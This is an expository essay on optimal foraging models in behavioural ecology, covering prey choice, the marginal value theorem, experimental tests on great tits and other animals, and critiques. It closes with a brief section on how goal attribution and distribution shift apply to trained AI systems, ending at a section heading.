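# Why optimizer models of evolved organisms fail outside their native environments, and what follows for AI

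## What it means to model an animal as an optimizer

Biologists who study behaviour often predict what an animal will do by supposing that it acts as if it were maximizing some quantity, such as the energy it gains per hour. They work out which behaviour would maximize that quantity and compare it with what the animal does. These models date from the 1960s, and biologists have since applied them to what animals eat, how long they search one spot before moving to the next, how long they mate and when they migrate. Such a model is an as-if optimizer model, meaning that it predicts the behaviour that would maximize the quantity without assuming that the animal computes the quantity or wants it.

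American crows in the towns of central California eat two species of walnut, which they open by dropping them on the ground from the air, repeatedly if necessary. Flying upward takes energy, so a crow wastes energy if it climbs higher than it needs to, but it must climb again if it drops the nut from too low to crack it. To use as little energy as possible, a crow should therefore drop harder nuts from greater heights, and fly higher over soft ground than over hard ground. *Avian prey-dropping behavior. II. American crows and walnuts* (1999) reports both patterns, as a theoretical model had predicted. The crows also dropped nuts from lower heights when many other crows were nearby, presumably because a nut that cracks far below its owner is easy to steal.

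Every model like this one uses the terms fitness, currency, constraint and decision. Fitness is an organism's expected contribution of offspring, or of gene copies, to later generations. A modeller can't measure fitness by watching a crow drop nuts for an afternoon, so they use a measurable stand-in, called the currency. *Optimal foraging* (Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov, 1977) sets out the assumption shared by the early feeding models: an animal's fitness depends on how efficiently it forages, measured in some currency that is usually energy, and natural selection has produced animals that forage so as to maximize that fitness. For the crow, the currency might be energy gained per minute or energy spent per nut opened, and these may favour different drop heights. A constraint is a limit that the model places on what the animal can do, perceive or know, such as the hardness of the shell or the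 crow's inability to see whether the last drop left a hairline crack. The decision is whatever remains free to vary, here the height of the drop.

Gardner (2019) points out that a trait can have an optimum without being at it. For example, five metres could be the best height from which to drop a hard walnut onto asphalt even if every crow in California dropped its walnuts from three. Gardner also notes that saying a trait has an optimum assumes an agent with a goal, since the optimum is whatever best serves that goal. One reason biologists use agents, according to Gardner, is that people find many logical problems far easier when they are recast as problems facing an agent with a goal.

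An animal's decision rule is the procedure that actually produces its behaviour, and an optimizer model doesn't specify it. A crow dropping nuts might remember a height for each kind of nut, or go a little higher after each failure, or climb for a fixed number of wingbeats and add a few for a heavy nut. Any of these rules could yield heights close to the calculated best, at least within the crow's native environment, which is the range of conditions in which selection or training shaped the disposition. This range can be hard to identify. Town crows drop nuts on asphalt, which is much younger than crows, so selection presumably shaped some broader tendency, perhaps to drop hard food on hard ground, or perhaps to learn from drops that fail. Green, in *The Future of Optimal Foraging Theory*, wanted experimenters to ask themselves two questions about the native environment: whether they were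 setting the animal a realistic problem, and whether the animal was answering the same question that they were asking.

### Which prey to take

Green dates foraging theory to two papers published back to back in *The American Naturalist* in 1966, one by MacArthur and Pianka and the other by Emlen. Clearer and more explicit mathematics followed in the 1970s. Two models from that period became standard, and both are simple enough to derive in full.

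Suppose a bird searches for two types of prey. A type 1 item contains E₁ units of energy and takes h₁ seconds to handle (catch, open and swallow). A type 2 item contains E₂ units and takes h₂ seconds. Type 1 has the higher profitability, E/h, which is the energy gained per second of handling. A large item can be less profitable than a small one if it takes long enough to open. While searching, the bird encounters λ₁ type 1 items and λ₂ type 2 items per second. The currency is the long-term average rate of energy gain, and the decision is whether to attack a type 2 item when the bird meets one.

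*Foraging Theory* (Stephens 1990) lists the constraints. The bird cannot search for items and handle them at the same time. It meets items one after another, at random, and passing one up takes no time or energy. It also has complete information, meaning it recognizes each type on sight and behaves as though it knew every value in the model. This last assumption is strong, and its placement among the constraints matters later, because a reader interested only in what the bird "wants" could easily miss it there.

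Let the bird eat only type 1, and let it search for S seconds in all. It meets λ₁S items, gains λ₁SE₁ units of energy, and spends λ₁Sh₁ seconds handling them. The whole business takes S + λ₁Sh₁ seconds. Divide the energy by the time and S cancels:

rate from type 1 alone = λ₁E₁ / (1 + λ₁h₁)

Now a type 2 item turns up. Attacking it brings in E₂ over the next h₂ seconds. If the bird ignores it and carries on as before, those same h₂ seconds bring in, on average, h₂ times the rate above. So the bird does better to attack only if

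E₂/h₂ > λ₁E₁ / (1 + λ₁h₁)

The textbook chapter *Optimal Foraging* gives the rule for any number of food types. The optimal diet starts with the most profitable type and adds the others in order of profitability, as long as each one's profitability exceeds the rate of energy intake that the better types together provide.

Suppose E₁ = 10 and h₁ = 5, so that type 1 yields 2 units per second of handling, and E₂ = 4 and h₂ = 8, so that type 2 yields 0.5. If the bird meets a type 1 item every ten seconds of search (λ₁ = 0.1), eating only type 1 yields 1/1.5, or about 0.67 units per second of search and handling combined. That is more than 0.5, so the bird should ignore type 2. In the eight seconds it takes to gain 4 units from a type 2 item, the bird could gain about 5.3 by searching for and eating type 1. If it meets a type 1 item only every 25 seconds of search (λ₁ = 0.04), eating only type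 1 yields 0.4/1.2, or about 0.33 units per second, so the bird should eat type 2 as well. The switch comes where 10λ₁/(1 + 5λ₁) = 0.5, which gives λ₁ = 1/15, or about 0.067.

The condition does not depend on the encounter rate of type 2, the poorer prey. This surprises most people, who expect a bird to start eating mediocre food once there is enough of it. The following rates, in units of energy per second, use the same numbers but vary the abundance of the poorer prey.

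| Encounter rate of better prey (λ₁) | Ignore poorer prey | Take both, λ₂ = 0.1 | Take both, λ₂ = 1 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.53 | Ignore |
| 0.067 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No difference |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.48 | Take |

In the top row, a tenfold increase in poor prey makes the undiscriminating bird worse off, because it now spends nearly all its time handling poor prey. A bird that takes both types gains at the rate (λ₁E₁ + λ₂E₂) / (1 + λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂). This is a weighted average of the rate from type 1 alone, with weight 1 + λ₁h₁, and the profitability of type 2, E₂/h₂, with weight λ₂h₂. More type 2 prey moves the average towards E₂/h₂, but it doesn't change whether the type 1 rate or E₂/h₂ is larger, and the decision to take type 2 depends only on that.

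The model also predicts that an animal either always takes a given type of item or never does. If the bird attacks type 2 items with some probability between zero and one, its average falls between the averages for always attacking them and never attacking them, so one of those two policies always does at least as well. This prediction has done poorly in tests.

Two of the assumptions fix what the symbols refer to. The first, as Stephens stresses, is that prey types are the forager's categories, not the taxonomist's. Small and large caterpillars of one species may be two types for a bird, while an insect and its mimic may be one. If the bird cannot tell two things apart, calculations of their separate profitabilities do not apply to it. The second assumption is that items arrive one at a time. The best behaviour differs when a forager meets two items together and must pick one, even though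 the currency is the same. *Optimal Foraging* notes that the energy in each item, rather than the energy per second of handling, may then decide which choice gives the higher long-term rate.

### When to leave a patch

Food often comes in clumps, such as a berry bush, a pine cone with insects in it, or a flower head. As an animal feeds, it depletes the clump, and at some point it would do better to go elsewhere. Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, published in 1976, gives the best time to leave. "Marginal" has its economic sense of the gain from one more unit, in this case one more second of feeding.

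Let F(t) be the energy that an animal has gained after t seconds in a patch. F starts at zero and rises, but it flattens as the patch empties. Let T be the time that it takes to travel to the next patch, and suppose for now that all patches are alike. Over a full cycle of travelling and feeding, the average rate of gain is

R = F(t) / (T + t)

Should the animal stay one second more? That second brings in energy at the current rate, which is the slope of F at time t. If the current rate is above the average R, the extra second pulls the average up, in the way that a good mark raises a student's average. If it is below R, the extra second drags the average down. The best moment to leave is therefore the moment at which the current rate has fallen to the average:

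F′(t) = F(t) / (T + t)

Setting the derivative of R to zero gives the same equation. The right-hand side is the long-term average for the whole habitat, so the time to leave one bush depends on how far away the others are.

In a patch where the gain is the square root of the time spent there, F(t) = √t, the animal has 1 unit after one second, 2 after four and 3 after nine. The slope of √t is 1/(2√t), so the condition becomes 1/(2√t) = √t/(T + t). This simplifies to T + t = 2t, so t = T, and the best stay is exactly as long as the trip. With nine seconds of travel, the animal should stay nine seconds and gain 3 units in an 18-second cycle, a rate of about 0.167. Leaving after four seconds gives 2/13, or 0.154, and staying for sixteen gives 4/25, or 0.160. Overstaying by seven seconds therefore lowers the rate by only 4 per cent, which shows that a large error in timing can have a small effect.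 If the patches are further apart and the trip takes 25 seconds, the best stay rises to 25 seconds and the best attainable rate falls to 0.1.

The effect of richer patches is less obvious, and Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, found the literature confused about it. Doubling the gain everywhere, so that F(t) = 2√t, does not change the best length of stay, because the factor of two appears on both sides of the equation and cancels. Calcagno and colleagues proved that this holds for any gain function when all the patches are alike.

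The result is different in a mixed habitat. Suppose half the patches give √t units of food in t seconds, half give 2√t, and the trip between patches takes ten seconds. The animal should leave each patch when its current rate of gain falls to the average for the habitat, 0.25 units per second. The poor patches reach that rate after four seconds and the rich ones after sixteen, so the animal stays longer where the food is better. But this depends on the shape of the gain curve. A patch that gives a large meal quickly and is then empty can be richer than one that gives food slowly, yet the animal should leave it sooner. The theorem is often summarized as "stay longer in better patches", and also as the opposite, but neither follows unless we specify how the gains build up.

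The model also leaves out a second economic reason for moving on. An animal that does not know in advance how good a patch is can learn from poor luck there that the patch is bad, and leave. Stephens credits this idea to Oaten (1977) and notes that both reasons sometimes apply. Charnov assumes the animal has complete information from the start, so it has nothing to learn.

Stephens adds a warning that is easy to skip over. The theorem states a condition that the best stay satisfies. It does not state a procedure for leaving, and an animal that satisfies the condition need not measure its current rate, compute the habitat average and compare them. The square-root patches show how much room this leaves. With trips of nine seconds, each of the following rules produces the perfect stay:

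- leave after nine seconds;
- leave when the current rate falls to one-sixth of a unit per second;
- stay as long as the last trip took.

An observer who watched only this habitat could not tell the three rules apart, because the animals would all appear to maximize their rate of gain. If the trips lengthen to 25 seconds, the animal that copies its travel time stays 25 seconds and still achieves the best rate. The other two still leave after nine seconds, so they gain 3 units in 34 seconds, a rate of 0.088 when 0.1 was possible. The copying rule also has a limit, since it gives the best stay only where gains follow a square root. The optimality model described all three animals equally well when trips took nine seconds, so an observer could not have used that success to predict which would cope with the change.

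### Fit, history and representation

The claim that an animal "maximizes" its rate of gain can mean several things. It can mean that the animal's behaviour fits a maximum, with its measured stays matching the formula's predictions. It can also mean that natural selection produced this fit, because ancestors that foraged this way left more descendants. Or it can mean that the animal represents the goal, so that an internal state stands for a high rate of gain and guides its behaviour. Each meaning requires different evidence. Measurements of time and weight may settle whether behaviour fits a maximum, but they can't show how the fit arose, and they provide little evidence about what goes on in the animal's head.

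Different disciplines base their ideas of rationality on different members of this set. In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues distinguish three senses of the word. In the economist's sense, choices are rational if they are consistent enough to count as maximizing some stable ordering, and nothing more is required. In the biologist's sense, behaviour is rational if it raises fitness. In the sense common in psychology and philosophy, a decision is rational if the reasoning behind it was appropriate. The paper also separates adaptation as a process from adaptation as a product. This distinction matters for foraging because selection is only one of several processes that can produce well-fitted behaviour. A crow may have learned its dropping heights last winter, for example, in which case selection explains the crow's ability to learn, and only indirectly the heights.

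Plants show most clearly that behaviour can fit a maximum without a represented goal. In *Plants, animals, and universal foraging strategies*, McNickle and Cahill (2008) grew yarrow, a common meadow plant, in long rectangular pots whose soil was either uniform or divided into patches of different quality, and tracked the roots with a small camera. The roots stayed longer and proliferated more in better patches, and the plants foraging in the best patches gained the most mass. McNickle and Cahill took this as support for the marginal value theorem, and *When Michaelis and Menten met Holling* reports that several plant species follow its predictions. The yarrow result is weaker evidence for exact rate-maximizing than it looks, because the theorem predicts longer stays in better patches only for some gain functions. Still, whatever fit there is occurs in an organism without a brain. Biologists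 have also used the theorem to study how long a virus, which nobody thinks has a goal in mind, should multiply inside a bacterium before bursting it.

An animal's behaviour can be directed at a goal, and not merely fit one, without the animal having the goal in mind. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) sorts biologists' talk of goals into three kinds. The first describes a goal-directed process, which reaches the same endpoint from different starting points and corrects for disturbances on the way, as the human body does when it holds the water content of the blood near 90 per cent. The second describes behaviour that results from a mental representation of a goal. The third treats an evolved organism as if it were a rational agent pursuing survival and reproduction. An example of the third is the explanation that a female rat kills her malformed young because she "knows" they will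 not survive and does not "want" to waste resources on them. This can be a good account of why selection favoured the behaviour whether or not the rat knows or wants these things.

Okasha discusses an example, due to the philosopher Larry Wright, in which the goal an animal's behaviour tracks differs from the benefit the behaviour provides. Certain freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial lights show that they move to keep the light around them roughly constant, but constant light is probably not the benefit that made the behaviour worth having. Wright thought the benefit was a steady oxygen supply. Okasha doubts Wright's biology and thinks a correlate of light, such as safety from predators, is more likely. In a lake, dimmer water is also safer, so "keeps the light constant" and "avoids predators" predict the same movements.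 Under a lamp the predictions differ, and the plankton move to keep the light constant.

### The intentional stance

Foraging models are a special case of a much more general method of prediction, which Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, called the intentional strategy, or the intentional stance. Someone using this strategy treats the object as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to desire. They then predict that it will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true. An optimality model does the same thing mathematically. The currency takes the place of the desire, the assumptions about what the animal can perceive and know take the place of the beliefs, and maximization takes the place of rationality.

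Dennett distinguished this stance from two others. From the physical stance, one uses a thing's material make-up and the laws of physics to predict what it will do. From the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But such predictions hold only while the clock's parts do what the designer counted on. One has to go back to the physics to predict, in Dennett's example, what the clock will do when someone pumps it full of liquid helium.

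The intentional stance has a very wide range. Dennett applied it to people, mammals, fish, clams, chess computers, thermostats and even apple trees. A gardener in a place with late storms, for example, should plant varieties that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. To show what the strategy excludes, Dennett used the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but everyone knew that already and chose the belief and desire to fit. Attributing a goal is useful when it yields predictions that were not available without it. The crow model meets this standard because we can use it to predict which nuts should go higher before anyone has watched a crow.

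Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one. A biologist can use the strategy without accepting this view. *Concepts of agency in biology*, a summary of later work by Okasha, describes as-if agency as a useful way of treating organisms that leaves open whether they really have the attributes of agents.

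Dennett regarded it as beyond serious doubt that people's behaviour shows a pattern that can be described in terms of beliefs and desires. He considered it a further empirical claim that the brain contains a second pattern of roughly the same shape, with a separate working part for each belief. He thought some version of this claim would probably prove correct, but he denied that it followed from the first. One can explain why the strategy works by saying that evolution designed people to believe and want what they ought to. Dennett thought this explanation true but strikingly uninformative, because it leaves out how the brain's machinery does this.

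The behaviour of a simple system can fit many interpretations of what it believes and wants. One may say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. Dennett observed that the same device will regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it is connected to a different sensor and switch. Nothing in the device itself is about warmth. As a system gains more ways of sensing and acting on the world, fewer such substitutions work, and it becomes harder to replace one interpretation with another. Dennett took the difference between thermostats and people to be one of degree, though a very great one.

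### Terms for trained AI systems

Similar questions arise when people predict what an AI system will do from a goal they attribute to it. In training, a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the system so that its outputs score better on some measure. In one common form of training, that measure is a reward, which is a number that a program, a person or another AI system assigns to what the system has just done. Deployment is the use of the system in the world after training. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations the system met in training, which are its native environment, and those it meets later. Goal attribution is the claim, inferred from a system's behaviour, that it pursues a certain goal. Like "maximizes" in biology, "pursues" can mean that the system's behaviour fits the goal, that training produced the fit, or that the system represents the goal. A high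 reward in training, by itself, shows only that the behaviour fitted the reward there. Whether training resembles natural selection closely enough for evidence about animals to apply to AI is a separate question.

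## How well foraging models predicted what animals do

Two early tests of the foraging models, both published in 1977, used great tits, small European songbirds. One tested the prey model, which predicts when a bird will ignore poor food, and the other tested the marginal value theorem, which predicts when it will leave a patch. In both experiments the birds did roughly, but not exactly, what the model predicted. Later researchers found similar discrepancies in many other animals.

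### Great tits at a conveyor belt

In a wood, it is hard to know how often a bird comes across each kind of prey. Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, controlled this by presenting food to five captive birds on a moving belt. The belt carried two types of prey made from mealworms, one more profitable than the other. When both types came past rarely, the birds took either. When the profitable type came past more often, they let the unprofitable type go by, however much of it there was.

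The birds' indifference to the amount of poor food is good evidence for the model because few simpler ideas predict it, whereas many predict that a bird will be choosier when good food is common.

The model also predicts that birds will switch suddenly to eating only the good prey once they encounter it above a critical rate, but the five birds switched gradually. Krebs and colleagues suggested that the birds were spending time sampling prey to learn how common and profitable each type was. This explanation keeps the model's currency, the long-term rate of energy gain, but drops its assumption that the bird has complete information from the start.

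*Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?* (Berec, Krivan and Berec, 2003) reports a later belt experiment that met the model's assumptions more closely. Prey arrived in random order, so a bird could not predict its next item, and the experiment used four encounter rates. When the birds met the better prey, they ate it in 95 per cent of cases. They were much less consistent with the poorer prey. Below the critical encounter rate, where the model predicts that they take all of it, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from "always attack" in 77 per cent of cases. Above that rate, where the model predicts that they take none, their behaviour differed from "always attack" in 67 per cent of cases, but they never excluded the poorer prey completely.

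The figures for the poorer prey make the model look slightly better than it is. A test may find no difference from "always attack" only because it had too few observations. And a bird that takes half the poor items it meets differs from "always attack" but is still far from "never attack".

Other animals, like great tits, fail to drop poor prey altogether. Stephens reports that tests have consistently rejected the all-or-nothing prediction, and also showed that the prediction disappears as soon as the model allows any variation in the animal's choices. A bird whose estimate of the rate at which it can get food varies slightly will sometimes judge a poor item worth taking and sometimes not, and near the critical rate either choice makes almost no difference to how much food it gets.

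Telling two kinds of prey apart also takes time, which the basic model ignores. Houston, Krebs and Erichsen (1980), in *Optimal prey choice and discrimination time in the great tit*, added that time to the model and tested the result on five captive birds. The addition can overturn the model's most surprising prediction, that the abundance of the poorer prey doesn't affect whether a bird should eat it. In the earlier numerical example, a bird that met a better item every ten seconds of search did best to ignore the poorer type, however common it was. Suppose a selective bird needs half a second to identify each item, while an unselective bird eats everything without checking. If poorer items also turn up every ten seconds, selectivity yields 0.625 units per second and taking everything yields 0.609, so the bird should still be selective. If poorer items turn up every second, selectivity yields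 0.488 and taking everything yields 0.526, because the selective bird spends so much time identifying food it then rejects.

The same observation can support one version of the model and count against another. The birds that Krebs and colleagues watched ignored poor prey however common it was, as the basic model predicts. That behavior would be hard to explain with a version in which birds identify prey slowly.

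### How long animals stay

Cowie tested the marginal value theorem on great tits in an aviary with several patches of food, all equally good at the start, and varied the time and energy needed to travel between them. The birds stayed longer in a patch when travel was harder, as the theorem predicts, but they generally stayed longer than predicted. *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time* (Pierce and Ollason, 1987) reports that Cowie had assumed a negligible difference between the energy used in searching and in travelling. Once Cowie included that difference in the model, the predicted and observed stays no longer differed significantly.

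Accounting for energy helped because a bird should move less often when travel takes more energy than searching. In the square-root patches used earlier to illustrate the theorem, the best stay was nine seconds when the trip took nine seconds. If each second of travel uses 0.05 units more energy than a second of searching, the trip uses an extra 0.45 units and the best stay rises to about twelve seconds.

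Animals usually stayed in a patch longer than the marginal value theorem predicted. *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs 2001) surveyed 26 quantitative tests and found that the animals' stays differed from the prediction in 23. In 19 of these, staying too long was the more common error. In two the animals tended to leave too early, and in two they made both errors about equally. The paper also lists seven studies whose results were inconsistent with the theorem but did not show the direction of the error.

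This count does not separate near misses from large errors. Ruddy ducks came close to the predicted time, while bluegill sunfish stayed between 4 and 157 per cent too long on average. Of the three studies that agreed with the theorem, two were of wild animals (bumblebees on natural flowers and hummingbirds at artificial ones) and one was of laboratory starlings, 11 of 12 of which matched the prediction. By my reading of Nonacs's list, the theorem's prediction held in two of eight field studies and one of eighteen studies of captive animals.

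That pattern would make sense if the theorem worked better where the behaviour evolved, but the numbers are very small. The bumblebee prediction was also a range of values, which is easier to match than a single value.

Nonacs argued that if the theorem were right and the animals merely imprecise, they should err in both directions, so a consistent bias means that the model leaves out something fundamental. But imprecision alone could produce a consistent bias. In the square-root patches, leaving seven seconds late lowers the rate of gain by only 4 per cent, while leaving seven seconds early lowers it by 23 per cent. An animal that cannot time its departures exactly should therefore aim to leave late, and its average stay will be longer than the theoretical optimum even if energy is all that matters.

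### Hunger, predators and mates

Nonacs's own explanation is that foraging animals have more to do than feed. To see how much difference this makes, Nonacs simulated a forager moving among patches with 20 hiding places each. A rich patch starts with twelve prey items, a medium patch with eight and a poor patch with four. In each time step the forager burns one unit of energy and checks one hiding place at random, gaining five units if it finds prey. It can store at most 50 units, and it starves at zero.

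Some patches also hide an ambush predator. The longer a forager has survived in a patch, the less likely a predator is there, so the chance of death is 10 per cent in the first step and falls by about 18 per cent of its value with each further step. Travelling to another patch carries a separate 5 per cent chance of death. Nonacs worked backwards from a final time step to calculate whether staying or leaving gave the higher expected fitness for every combination of energy reserves, remaining prey and danger.

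A forager that has spent ten steps in a patch has about a 1.4 per cent chance of dying if it stays for one more. If it leaves, the chance is 14.5 per cent, because it must survive both the trip and the dangerous first step in a new patch. Even with only four items left, the old patch yields an average of one unit per step, which covers what the forager burns. A forager with large reserves can stay in a nearly empty patch for safety, but a starving one has to move on.

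Nonacs ran the simulation with three currencies: survival, food invested in offspring, and matings. In the mating version, each patch also contains four potential mates, so a patch that is running out of food is still worth searching. The figures below give the fitness of a forager that follows the marginal value theorem as a percentage of the best strategy's fitness.

| Conditions | Survival | Offspring | Matings |
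|---|---|---|---|
| Constant danger in patches, no extra danger in travel | 98 | 99 | 91 |
| Constant danger in patches, dangerous travel | 78 | 96 | 84 |
| Danger in patches falls with time, dangerous travel | 21 | 78 | 45 |

The top row is closest to the theorem's assumptions, and following the theorem there does nearly as well as the best strategy, even though the forager has a 5 per cent chance of dying at every step. Danger matters when the forager can reduce it by moving less. In the bottom row, a forager that maximizes its rate of energy gain keeps walking into new patches, and its survival falls to about a fifth of the best possible.

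The simulation shows that these factors can make animals stay longer, and most of the errors were stays longer than predicted. It can't show that the factors caused the errors in the 26 studies, most of which, as Nonacs acknowledges, did not describe them explicitly. One experiment with blue jays suggests that hunger matters, because the birds overstayed in empty patches and did so more if the experimenters had fed them beforehand. Predation is harder to support as an explanation, because many of the animals were in laboratories without predators and would have to have behaved as though predators might be present.

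### Prey that moves

Sih and Christensen's 2001 review found that the prey model was worse at predicting the diets of animals that attack mobile prey. *Increasing availability of palatable prey induces predator-dependence*, a later study of predation, gives the two explanations they offered.

Both explanations in that study concern what happens before the predator captures its prey. Researchers often measure handling time from the moment of capture, which leaves out the pursuit, and that can be long. Suppose a moth contains 10 units of energy and takes five seconds to eat, while a grub contains 4 units and takes four seconds. The moth yields 2 units per second of handling and the grub yields 1, so the moth looks like the better prey. But if every moth requires a five-second chase and the bird catches only two in five, an average attack yields 4 units and takes seven seconds, or about 0.57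 units per second. The grub is then the better prey, and a bird that prefers grubs seems to be making a mistake only because the measurement left out the chase and the failed attacks.

The other explanation is that a predator's diet depends more on which prey it manages to catch than on which prey it chooses. A fish that attacks everything it sees will have mostly slow prey in its stomach. Stephens points out more generally that diets reflect both what an animal encounters and what it decides to attack, so stomach contents are poor evidence of choice.

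Immobile prey removes much of this difficulty. *The Effects of a Competitor on the Foraging Behaviour of the Shore Crab* describes a classic case, in which shore crabs eat mussels. Given unlimited mussels in the laboratory, the crabs chose sizes close to the predicted best. When the supply was limited and those sizes ran out, they took progressively less valuable mussels, both larger and smaller. The paper cautions that such experiments leave out most of the constraints a crab would face in nature.

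Even when prey are easy to catch, an apparent preference for some kinds may have another cause. Cicada killers are wasps that stock their nests with cicadas. *Near-Optimal Foraging in the Pacific Cicada Killer* treats cicadas as essentially immobile because they rely on camouflage and rarely escape. In the mountains of Arizona, one species of these wasps took two kinds of cicada and never took two much smaller kinds. Few of the small cicadas were still alive by the time the wasps were hunting, so the wasps may not have been selecting prey as the prey model predicts.

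### Direction and amount

How well foraging models did depends on whether they are judged on qualitative or quantitative predictions. A qualitative prediction gives the direction of an effect (longer trips lead to longer stays), while a quantitative one gives the amount (a nine-second trip leads to a nine-second stay). Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov concluded in *Optimal Foraging* (1977) that the available data supported the simple models reasonably well. In 1986, Stephens and Krebs tabulated 125 studies and found only 11 unambiguous quantitative fits. About 64 per cent of the studies had not set out to test quantitative predictions, so the models did well in perhaps a quarter of the 45 or so that had.

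The models' qualitative predictions have a far better record. One is that animals stay longer in a patch when travel between patches takes longer. Stephens knew of only two exceptions, and thought this was perhaps the most general finding from two decades of modelling in behavioural ecology. Another is that animals tend to attack the most profitable prey. Russell Gray, a severe critic of the theory, tabulated the relevant studies and found that this held in over 75 per cent of them. He dismissed the success as trivially obvious. The ecologist Thomas Schoener replied that it had not been obvious earlier, when ecologists were mostly arguing about whether animals were selective at all.

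Stephens concludes from this only that animals tend to choose options that give more food in less time. Many models besides strict rate-maximizing would predict the same, so the success of the qualitative predictions is weak evidence for the model's particular currency. The quantitative tests could have provided stronger evidence, but they mostly went against that choice of currency.

Foraging models can also get the direction of an effect wrong. In Nonacs's simulations of survival and mating, foragers left slightly more food behind in the best patches when travel was harder, whereas the marginal value theorem predicts that they would leave less.

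### Whether a foraging model can fail

Pierce and Ollason thought that biologists had made the theory impossible to refute. They objected that Cowie concluded from the improved fit that the great tits foraged optimally, when the next step should have been to measure the costs of travelling and searching. They compared such repairs to epicycles, the small extra circles that let early astronomers predict the planets' positions very accurately while still believing that the planets went round the earth.

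They claimed more generally that one can always find, in retrospect, some function for which an animal's behaviour is optimal. If a bird gains energy too slowly, one can suppose that it is also avoiding hawks or looking for a mate. One can also keep the currency and change the assumption about what the animal perceives. Gould and Lewontin had already made a similar complaint about adaptive explanations in general.

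Research on predation partly supports the complaint. In Nonacs's model, predators make foragers stay longer in a patch. In an earlier model by Joel Brown, an animal gives up food for safety, and Brown and colleagues found that kangaroo rats and fox squirrels used patches less when the risk of predation rose. Predation risk can therefore explain either a long stay or a short one, and it predicts nothing until someone specifies where the danger lies and whether staying reduces it. Nonacs does specify this, so observations could contradict the predictions. Desert rodents, for example, should stay longer in each patch if the main threat is rattlesnakes, because snakes lie in wait, and should spend more time in refuges if the main threat is owls.

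The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith had already granted part of the objection in 1978. By Pierce and Ollason's account, he held that a modeller must assume optimality and can test whether the behaviour serves a specific function. Pierce and Ollason replied that there can then be no evidence for optimal foraging. They are right, but this is less damaging to the modeller than it seems. Although the conveyor-belt experiment could never have shown that great tits are optimal, it could show whether a particular currency, combined with particular constraints, predicted their choices. The birds' gradual switching counted against that combination.

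In a reply published in the same issue as Pierce and Ollason's attack, Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel accused the pair of misunderstanding what optimality modellers claim. They wrote that "fitness" has a definite technical meaning in any specific model, even if people use the word loosely in conversation, and that the deepest axioms of every science are circular. They agreed with some of the later criticisms, in particular those about problems in analysing foraging behaviour. The two sides disagreed less about the weakness of the existing tests than the attack's title suggests.

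Nonacs and Dill developed this defence in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?* (1993). They treated optimization as a way of building models, including competing models of the same behaviour. A perfectly adapted organism leaves the most possible offspring by definition, and they thought ecologists should not try to test that claim. But "these ants maximize energy" and "these ants minimize deaths" are separate models, and an experiment can reject either.

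This answers the charge that no foraging model can fail, but only partly answers the charge about repairs, because a biologist who keeps rejecting models will eventually find one that fits, if only by luck. Nonacs and Dill themselves warned against explaining after the fact why a model works when the data suggest it doesn't.

### Using a repaired model somewhere new

A repair that fits the old data may still be wrong, and the error shows up when conditions change. Suppose the trip takes nine seconds and a bird in the square-root patches stays for 16 seconds, when the theorem predicts nine. Each of the three repairs below fits this stay exactly, but they predict different stays for a trip of 25 seconds.

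| Assumption added to the model | Stay with 9-second trips | Stay with 25-second trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 25 |
| Reaching a patch takes 7 seconds longer than the observer thought | 16 | 32 |
| Each trip carries a danger equivalent to losing 0.875 units of food | 16 | 35 |
| Travelling costs 0.097 units per second more than searching | 16 | 64 |

A good fit to nine-second trips gives no reason to prefer a prediction of 32 seconds to one of 64. All three repairs predict that the bird will stay longer when the trip is longer, so we can predict the direction of the change much more confidently than its size. Predicting the size requires evidence for the added assumption that doesn't come from the stays themselves, such as more careful timing of the trips or a measurement of how much energy the bird burns in flight.

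Nonacs and Dill studied how the ant *Lasius pallitarsis* trades off food against danger. They fed colonies liquid diets of five strengths and measured how much the brood grew per load of food. When two patches were equally dangerous, the ants preferred the one with stronger food, and when the food was the same, they preferred the safer patch. Nonacs and Dill then made the richer patch the more dangerous one. The difference in energy between the patches did not significantly predict how much the ants used the risky patch, but the difference in expected colony growth explained 82 per cent of the variation. The ants used the two patches equally at about the point where the extra growth from the better food made up for the workers lost getting it. Because the growth figures came from separate measurements, Nonacs and Dill could not adjust them to make the model fit.

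A repaired model can also become more credible by predicting something new. Bernard Roitberg modelled fruit flies searching trees for fruit in which to lay eggs, and compared flies that overestimated how quickly they would find the next patch with flies that underestimated it. When the errors were large, the flies that underestimated did worse. Roitberg therefore predicted that overestimating would be more common in wild flies, and Nonacs reports that observation confirmed this.

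Other currencies have generalized less well across species. Yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, preferred a steady supply of food when they were getting enough to maintain their weight and a variable supply when they were not. This suggests that they minimize the chance of falling short of some critical amount of food, since a bird that would fall short on the average supply does better to gamble. Stephens notes early indications that the same switch may not occur in bananaquits, which are tropical songbirds.

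Adding realism also makes a model harder to use elsewhere. Nonacs concedes that models that include hunger and danger are unlikely to make predictions that apply as broadly as those of the marginal value theorem. To apply one to a new population, a biologist may need to know how its predators hunt, how good the habitat is, how hungry the animals are likely to be and what they are looking for besides food.

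Even the ant result doesn't show what ants would do with an unfamiliar food. An ant presumably can't work out how each load affects the colony's growth, so it must respond to cues it can detect, such as the sweetness of the liquid. With the diets in the experiment, responding to such cues led to roughly the choices that were best for growth. The colony-growth model would predict that ants avoid a liquid that tasted rich but did nothing for the brood. However, the model's close fit on the original diets is little reason to believe they would.

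## Decision rules that work in the wild and fail in the laboratory

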